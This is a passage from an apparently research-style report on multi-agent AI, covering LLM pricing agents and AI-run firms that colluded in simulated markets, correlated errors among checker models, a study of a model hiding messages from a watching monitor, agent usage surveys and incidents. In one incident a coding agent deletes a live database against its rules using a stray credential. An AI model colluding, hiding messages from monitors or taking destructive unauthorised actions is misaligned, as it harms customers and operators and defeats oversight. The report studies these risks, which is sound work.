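*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t* and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, adjusted for an equal share of the target. A positive *S* indicates synergy, but a negative *S* doesn't rule it out, because the sum counts redundant information several times.

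Short records can show apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which kept the agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. If the shuffled data had shown as much synergy as the real data, coordination between the agents would not have been the cause.

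The main experiment had 600 games with GPT-4.1. A third of the groups had plain instructions, a third gave each agent a persona, and a third had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl found synergy in all three conditions, but only by pooling the games. About 3.5% of individual games were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Groups told to think about the others developed more distinct roles and aligned better with the target.

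The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Success was more likely when a group had both synergy and redundancy, a combination Riedl interprets as different roles in pursuit of a common goal. Synergy alone did not predict success. The experiment did not test whether a group does better than a single agent, which could find the number by repeatedly halving the range. In a preliminary experiment, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

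*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues from these results that researchers should run such tests before they credit a team's success to emergence. This would help correct exaggerated claims about teamwork. For safety, though, the comparison with a single system matters more, because an ability is just as dangerous if a team gets it from a larger budget rather than from emergence.

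### How long a combination stays ahead

Public benchmarks give some idea of whether combinations of models keep their lead as single models improve. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built from existing models. The system works on each puzzle separately in text, images and computer code. A judge model then reads all the candidate answers together with the reasoning behind them and picks one. Unlike a vote, this can select a correct answer that most attempts missed.

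The system scored 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified score at the time. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Land also found that detailed instructions and repeated refinement lowered the score because they made the candidate answers more alike, and a judge can't pick a correct answer when all the candidates make the same mistake.

Land's lead lasted only days before Google announced a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends more computation on hard problems. A developer could build a system like Land's from newer models, so this result doesn't prove that single models have overtaken combinations in general. Deep Think may also have been a combination, since customers can't see whether a product like it makes one attempt at a puzzle or many.

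In another experiment, Tran and Kiela compared several generations of Gemini models without a limit on thinking. Better models raised the scores of both single agents and sequential teams, and the single agents usually stayed slightly ahead. Combinations may therefore provide some abilities shortly before the next model has them on its own. If so, a strong combination of current models would be a useful warning of what a single model could soon do.

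### One model in two sets of software

The software around a model can matter more than the number of models. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model, obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games.

| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
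|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations in compressed form | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The technology site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the model scored 96.7% in the second harness with its extra reasoning switched off, 34 percentage points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. In games the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the second.

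OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software kept the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra also show a large difference.

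GPT-6 Astra on its own is not a team, but adding a very limited service, a program that stores and compresses text, reduced the share of points the model missed from 37.3% to 0.1%. Testing the model in the standard harness would have badly underestimated it, and testing the storage program alone would have revealed nothing alarming. A component's score is therefore evidence of what it can do in one setting, and it may do much more in another. Testers can reduce this problem by using the best harness they can find and repeating the test when the harness changes.

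Drexler proposes limiting a service by giving it no memory between tasks. These results support his view that memory makes a great difference, at least in games where a player has to remember what it has tried. They also show how easily a customer could undo the limit, since nobody retrained GPT-6 Astra between the two tests.

### Whether teams keep to ethical limits

A high score does not show that a team will refuse the requests its members would refuse on their own. The comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela measured correct answers and completed tasks, and Tran and Kiela explicitly excluded safety constraints. A team could be more cautious than a single agent, because any member can object. It could also be less cautious if each member sees only a harmless-looking part of the job or assumes that the orchestrator has already approved the whole.

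A controlled experiment could settle this for particular models by giving the same requests to single agents and to teams of the same model, and comparing how often they refuse. Some of the requests would need to be harmless, because a team in which any member can veto a request might refuse more of everything. The experiment would also have to check what the team finally produced, because one agent's refusal achieves little if the orchestrator passes the job to another. Researchers have already shown that people can misuse a combination of models even when testers have judged each model safe by itself.

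## Experiments on markets and populations of AI systems

The members of a team work for one user on one task. AI services also meet systems that belong to other people, as when two shops' pricing programs react to each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which such meetings fail:

- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. For example, two cars pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance and block its path.
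- **Conflict:** systems with partly different goals reach an outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. For example, fishing agents empty a lake that could have supplied them all for years.
- **Collusion:** systems that people want to compete cooperate at someone else's expense. For example, two shops' pricing programs both keep prices high.

Hammond's team tested the first failure by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rule of pulling left. Although each followed a correct rule, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. To illustrate conflict, the team cites GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept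 the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

They expect miscoordination to become rarer as models communicate better. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable system can be better at pursuing its owner's interests against everyone else's.

### Prices above the competitive level

Economists study collusion by pricing programs in a simple simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make, and in every round both set a price. The share of customers who buy from firm *i* at price *p*ᵢ is

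*q*ᵢ = exp((2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The competitive price is about 1.47. When both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. At that price each firm's profit is about 50% higher, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

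Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each possible price, given recent prices, and revises its estimates after every round. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. The result also held when sellers had unequal costs and when there were more sellers.

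Such programs need long training, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced them with GPT-4, which needs no extra training. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and wrote itself notes for the next one. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

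The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. One version told agents not to undermine profitability. The other mentioned aggressive pricing and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged 1.69 with the second and were higher with the first, where profits came close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version also knew that lower prices increase sales, since they said so in all 20 trials, so the wording seems to have changed what they emphasised. Telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken the incentive to collude, made almost no difference.

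In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The effect is weaker in some other models. Garra (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and found prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions, but in only 29% with the second.

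Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but did not fully remove the excess. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third, randomised seller had the strongest effect.

### Looking for punishment

High prices can have several causes. One is collusion, which is classically explained by each seller expecting its rivals to punish a price cut. In the four-seller market used in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each seller earns 0.20 per round if all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if all charge the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep charging the monopoly price earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If the others then drop to the competitive price and the seller has to match it, it earns 0.12 less per round than if it had never cut. Two rounds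 of punishment therefore make the cut unprofitable, provided the seller cares enough about later profits.

Researchers can look for this pattern by letting two programs finish learning, forcing one to cut its price, and watching how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues found that prices fell for a limited period and then gradually returned to high levels, which they interpreted as punishment and forgiveness.

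Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and questioned that interpretation. With learning switched off, prices in 914 of 1,024 pairs of programs returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point. Forcing a program to raise its price set off the same response as forcing it to cut. If the response were a punishment, it should follow only a cut, because a rival's higher price does the other seller no harm.

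*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a compatible result mathematically. Under certain conditions, Q-learning programs end up charging the high price whatever their rivals do. Customers pay the same whether or not retaliation keeps prices high, but a rule against retaliation would not lower prices that stay high without it.

With language models, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' previous prices:

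price now = constant + *γ* × own last price + *δ* × rival's last price

Under the first version of the instructions, *γ* was 0.48 and *δ* was 0.10. If a rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one round, these estimates imply a cut of about 0.01 in the next round and 0.005 in the one after. This is consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but ordinary competition would also lead a seller to cut its price. By the demand formula above, a seller that chose its best price for the next round, expecting its rival to keep the lower price, would cut by about 0.04.

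Their other test gives better evidence about causes. They returned finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average over 3,024 trials, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The agents' written plans therefore influence their prices, although the researchers also erased the agents' other notes. It is less clear how often fear of a price war matters in normal play, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned one.

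### Markets with different models

Drexler expected differences between systems to make collusion harder. Lee tested this with inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The collusion index compares average profit *π* in the last 50 rounds with the competitive profit *π*ᶜ and the monopoly profit *π*ᵐ:

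index = (*π* − *π*ᶜ) / (*π*ᵐ − *π*ᶜ)

It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Average index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
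| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

In most runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, so their negative index does not mean that they competed. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

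Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers and two DeepSeek sellers had much higher prices than markets with DeepSeek alone, apparently because Gemini started with high prices and stopped cutting them while they were still high. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the same-model markets, and after correction for multiple comparisons the difference was significant on just one of Lee's two tests.

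There was also little sign that sellers punished undercutting in the later rounds. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek charged about 0.06 less than Gemini and earned more.

### Mistakes that models share

People who use one AI system to check another also rely on differences between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using test results for 349 models in one collection and 71 in another. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially, and some pairs almost always did. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87%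 of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

Shared errors weaken voting as well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

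For a checker, the important figure is how often it misses a fault that another checker has already missed:

share of faults that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose the hospital has two services that check translated letters, and each misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If the second misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, this rises to 6% (10% × 60%). Out of 1,000 faulty letters, 60 would get through instead of 10.

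To find the problem, the hospital would have to run both checkers on the same faulty letters and count the ones that neither caught. Testing the checkers separately would not reveal it, because each would still miss 10% overall. Published rates of agreement on wrong answers can't replace this test, because they measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

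### Conventions that nobody chose

Populations of AI systems can also develop shared habits. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studied this with a naming game. In each round, two agents choose a name from the same list and score if they match. They can consult a record of earlier rounds, but nobody tells them which name to prefer. A match gives both agents a reason to choose that name again, so one name can spread until the whole population uses it.

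The researchers also counted which name won when there were only two:

| Names on offer | Winner | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 of 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 of 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 of 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 of 40 |

If neither name had an advantage, each would win about half the runs. The result for F and J is close enough to half that it could be chance, but the other three results are not. When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they already preferred A before the first round, and the population settled on A.

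The two driving models failed because each had learned a different convention, so a shared one would have helped them. But the winning convention may reflect a quirk of the underlying model. If pricing agents had a similar preference for certain round numbers, they could settle on the same price without planning to collude. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers did something like this in the first round, when every Gemini seller charged 3.00 and every Claude seller charged 2.50.

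### Simulated markets with search and negotiation

The pricing games fix who competes with whom. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source simulation from Microsoft in which agents choose their trading partners, as they would in an open market. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and buy, while other agents represent the businesses. The customers and businesses are invented, so researchers can compare the purchases with what each customer wanted. They use the simulation to measure how much both sides gain from the market and how vulnerable its agents are to manipulation and bias.

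This lets researchers study problems that a pricing game leaves out. For example, an agent might accept a poor offer because it came first, or believe a false claim in a business's description. Researchers could change only the order of the search results and see whether the agents buy from different businesses.

Agents have more ways to misbehave when they can interact in more ways. Fish and colleagues note that when Andon Labs, which runs simulated businesses with AI managers, let its models communicate, the models used this to collude. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading program that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark because this raised its profit. Neither the models nor the trading program had been instructed to break a market's rules.

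In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models ran firms that chose how much of several products to supply. The models divided the market, each concentrating on different products. This division is harder to interpret than high prices. Lee notes that the firms had different costs and that each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. Some such specialisation would also happen under ordinary competition.

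### Comparison with Drexler's conditions

The pricing experiments had some of the conditions that Drexler expected to help collusion and lacked others.

| Drexler's condition | In the pricing experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Two to four sellers | High prices with both two and four, but no test with dozens |
| Similar systems | The same model or a mixture | Two models often colluded as much as one, while four different models mostly did not |
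| Repeated, visible decisions | Hundreds of rounds with public prices | High prices were common, but no comparison with single decisions |
| Collusion survives a defector | One seller could undercut the rest | Prices stayed high despite small undercuts, but fell when Garra added a third seller |
| Shared knowledge | Fish and colleagues did not tell agents that their rival was an AI system | High prices appeared anyway |

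The last result is the most awkward for Drexler's argument. He wanted to withhold the information that systems would need to plan a deception together, but sellers can keep prices high without such a plan, either by responding to prices that everyone can see or because they all tend to start with high prices.

Drexler would also remove memory between tasks. That might prevent punishment, but it could make the service worse at its job. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for a monopolist, it found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes and in only 6 of 12 without them.

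None of this directly tests Drexler's main proposal, which is to have critics check other systems' answers. A critic whose job is to find faults has different incentives from a seller that profits when its rivals also charge more. Experiments on secret messages are more relevant to critics. Hammond and colleagues report one in which a model hid information in ordinary text for another model to decode while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. The researchers assigned the models this task, so the experiment measures whether they can send such messages, not whether they would choose to.

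### Few models, short runs and no real money

Lee used the cheapest model from each company, with reasoning set as low as possible, and does not expect the ranking of the models to last. Another model could have a different opening price or react differently to undercutting. Testing four models is therefore enough to show that the choice of model matters, but not to predict prices in a market where firms use dozens of models and replace them every few months.

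The runs are also short. A program that changes its price every hour would complete 300 rounds in less than two weeks. In a real market, high prices might attract new competitors over the following year, or sellers might gradually learn to undercut one another.

Small experiments can easily miss rare failures such as the 2010 flash crash, when US share prices briefly collapsed. If a severe failure occurs in a fraction *f* of runs, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs is (1 − *f*)²⁰. This chance is 5% when *f* is about 14%, so 20 runs without a severe failure can't rule out a failure rate that regulators would find unacceptable.

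Nobody loses money in these simulations either. The manager of a real shop would probably notice that a price of 3.00 had driven away most customers, and would change it. But a manager who saw profits rise might leave the program alone, so human oversight could correct prices that hurt the firm and leave in place prices that hurt its customers.

Data from real markets can help answer some of these questions. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations. Lee reports that margins rose only when both stations adopted the software. This suggests that the programs' reactions to each other mattered. However, the stations chose whether to adopt the software, so other differences between them may explain part of the increase. Researchers also could not rerun the same market with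 a different program.

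## What surveys and usage data show about deployed AI services

By February 2026, developers had published at least 177,000 tools for AI agents. But a few of these tools account for most downloads, and most of the widely used agents run on models from three companies. Drexler's world of many services therefore exists only in part, because agents can use a huge range of software but there are far fewer independent AI systems using it.

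### A count of agent tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted the tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the Smithery registry, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove entries that were not MCP servers. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

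Many of these tools are not AI services. For example, a tool that sends an email is ordinary software, and the AI is in the agent that decides to use it. The count is therefore better evidence of what agents can access than of how many AI services exist.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the tools into three types. The table shows each type's share of all the tools and its share of downloads over the whole period.

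| Type | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads or gathers data | Search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: plans or analyses | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: changes something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though only about a third of tools are action tools. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) repeats the download figures as the share of action tools that agents use, which could wrongly suggest that most tools are now action tools.

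The sorting seems fairly reliable. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items and agreed with the model 81% of the time (a kappa of 0.7). The download figures have more serious problems. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records from NPM and PyPI, two sites that distribute software packages. A download doesn't show that an agent used the tool. The records leave out tools that run on remote servers, and Stein warns that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out.

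The method also counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose 100 people install a browser server with 20 action tools, and 900 people install a search server with 2 perception tools. The action share is then

(100 × 20) / (100 × 20 + 900 × 2) ≈ 53%

even though only 10% of the installations were of the server that acts. A few popular servers with long lists of tools could therefore produce much of the increase. Downloads are in fact very concentrated: the top 13 servers account for 79% of downloads on NPM and 43% on PyPI. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a web browser.

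The trend is still probably real. Hobby projects don't explain it, because the action share rose even more among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. But it is a trend in what developers install, and servers for software development and other IT work account for 90% of downloads.

The share of general-purpose tools matters more for governance than the overall count. These tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, although human labellers agreed with the model less often on this classification (72%, kappa 0.3). A browser tool, for example, lets an agent use any website it can log in to, so if developers increasingly choose such tools, limits on agents' permissions are weakening.

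### What developers disclose about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 finished products, rather than tools, as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. Each agent had to be publicly available, able to do general-purpose work, and either popular or from a major developer. The researchers read public documents and sometimes tried demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved.

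The survey covered eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 AI agents, or 240 entries in all. It found no public information for 135 of them. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the survey found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only one with information in all eight categories. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one.

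Only four agents had their own system card, a document that describes a system's risks and the tests its developer ran. The others had at most a card for the underlying model, which is a poor substitute because the same model can score very differently in two harnesses, as GPT-6 Astra did.

Some firms may test their agents without publishing the results, so a lack of documents doesn't prove that a firm did no testing. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from "none". They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Customers comparing these products would have the same difficulty as the researchers, because they couldn't tell a firm that tests carefully but publishes nothing from one that doesn't test.

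### Many products on a few models

Staufer and colleagues report that almost all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. They don't give an exact count in their main findings, and "almost all" may be too strong. They note that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the agents come from firms incorporated in China. If those five use only their developers' models, at most 25 of the 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

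This is still a high concentration. If the hospital's four firms each chose one of the three model families, at least two firms would use the same one. That would weaken Drexler's case against collusion and make correlated errors more likely.

Two products built on the same model can have different tools, instructions and data, and these differences can prevent some shared failures. For example, an extraction service that must fill in a date field will not lose the date just because another service on the same model did. But different instructions won't help if the model's developer releases a faulty update, raises prices or has an outage. Any of these can affect many firms on the same day, including firms that have never dealt with one another.

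Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different providers. This makes a customer less dependent on any one provider, but it makes the concentration harder to measure. Two hospitals could run the same product on different models, or rival products on the same model, and a list of the products they bought wouldn't show which models they used.

Staufer and colleagues point out that concentration has a safety advantage because evaluators can study a few models in depth instead of hundreds. They also stress that an agent's risks depend on its tools and on how much it can do without approval. Testing three model families well would reduce the work of testing each agent, but each agent would still need to be tested.

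### Usage figures from Anthropic

AI companies can see more of what happens after release than outside researchers can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code and on the company's API, which lets other firms' software use its models. Anthropic reported the figures itself and sells the products they describe.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Most turns end quickly, as a bounded service should, but a user can start another immediately, so a long project may consist of hundreds of short turns.

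For the API, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each of which is one use of a tool by a model. Nearly half were for software engineering. Claude itself classified the calls, with these results:

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A human involved in some way | 73% |
| An action that appears irreversible | 0.8% |

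Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which suggests that people supervise individual steps less when there are more of them. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic usually could not tell tests from real use.

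In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

The largest figure for agents running at once comes from Anthropic, which stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* both repeat Anthropic's statement without independently confirming the number.

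The number running at once doesn't reveal how long each agent works. If the number stays steady, then

agents running = agents started per hour × average hours each one runs

Keeping 30,000 agents running at once takes 180,000 new agents an hour if each runs for ten minutes, but only 1,250 if each runs for a day. The ten-minute agents would look like a large set of bounded services, and the day-long ones more like a permanent workforce. Anthropic's agents all work for one company, presumably on its own models. This is evidence that one organisation can run tens of thousands of agents together, but not that a market of independent services has formed.

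### Dealings between agents of different firms

Open exchange is probably the hardest form of composition to govern, but neither Stein, nor Staufer and colleagues, nor Anthropic's study of autonomy reports how often agents from different firms deal with one another. They provide only indirect evidence.

Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools. Only six, all of them business platforms, support A2A, the protocol for handing tasks to other agents. This suggests that agents are connected to tools much more often than to other firms' agents. But a platform can support A2A without any customer using it, and a customer can use it to link two agents inside the same firm. Agents can also deal with each other without A2A, by email or through a website.

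Stein's data include a category for tools that let agents interact with other agents, but it combines an agent's own helpers with agents from third parties. The category therefore can't be used to distinguish agents working together inside a firm from agents trading between firms. The number of MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but this is also only indirect evidence of such trade, because the recipient may be an ordinary shop.

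Better figures would be difficult to collect, because no single party is well placed to see these dealings. A shop can count how often other agents deal with its own sales agent only if it can recognise them. Six of the 30 agents in the Index present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and only seven publish stable details by which a website could recognise them. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

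Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. If all four of the hospital's firms built their services on Claude, Anthropic's models would process the referral letter, the symptoms, the score and the booking. The company would then have most of the pieces of an interaction graph, but it might have no way to tell that they belonged to one patient.

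### What tools and documents reveal about behaviour

Counts of public tools can give early notice of what agents are about to do. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A regulator tracking these tools would have known that agents could soon manage people's appointments, but not whether they would do it well.

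A narrow tool limits what an agent can do. If the hospital's booking agent has only a calendar tool, it may book the wrong slot, but it can't order medicine. An observer who knows only that an agent has a browser tool can infer almost nothing about its work, because the same tool can book a flight or delete a patient's record. Tool counts will therefore become less informative as developers rely more on general-purpose tools.

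Agents may also stop relying on public tools. The share of new MCP servers whose code showed signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein notes that agents able to write a reliable tool for each task would not need to publish it, and that the method would then stop working.

Published documents have a different weakness. They describe a product as it leaves the developer, but users can change its settings. HubSpot's platform for building business agents requires human approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act without approval. Claude Code also asks for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic, new users turn this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users who have had around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The documented default therefore does not describe a large share of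 experienced users' sessions.

The experienced users were not necessarily being careless. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. Only records of use could show this change, but they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Services like the hospital's could be missing from all these public sources. The Index excludes agents built for one field, and Stein's count excludes tools that firms keep private. A specialised medical service could have thousands of customers without appearing in either, and outsiders might not learn how it behaves until something goes wrong.

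## What incidents have shown

Investigators have studied a few failures of automated systems closely. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs helped drive US share prices down and back up within minutes. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a small company's live database during a routine task, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. People had set limits in each case, but the limits did not cover one way the parts could act together.

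### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. It ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that they released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

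The market was already nervous. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), describes bad economic news from Europe and sellers struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* says the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished selling within 20 minutes.

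This program fits the definition of a bounded service well, since it had one task and a fixed quantity to sell. Its speed limit tied its sales to trading volume, which is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Other programs were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds. Suppose 40,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the program sells 3,600 in the next. If other programs then trade the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 80,000 a minute, it sells 7,200, even though no new buyer has arrived.

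The fall also spread between markets. Chilton explains that traders who profit from price differences moved to other venues, and that disruption was widespread within minutes. Before any regulator could react, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and futures prices then began to recover. The seller's program had no rule to stop it when prices collapsed.

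People disagreed about the cause from the start. MarketWatch's headline blamed an algorithm, while Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The 2010 report had not identified him. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such deceptive orders. How much they contributed to the crash remains disputed, and nobody can test what would have happened without them or without the large sale.

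### The loss of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data, using a credential it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

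Several limits should have prevented this or made it harmless:

| Limit | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked | The agent deleted the volume without asking |
| The task concerned only the test copy | The agent assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only that copy |
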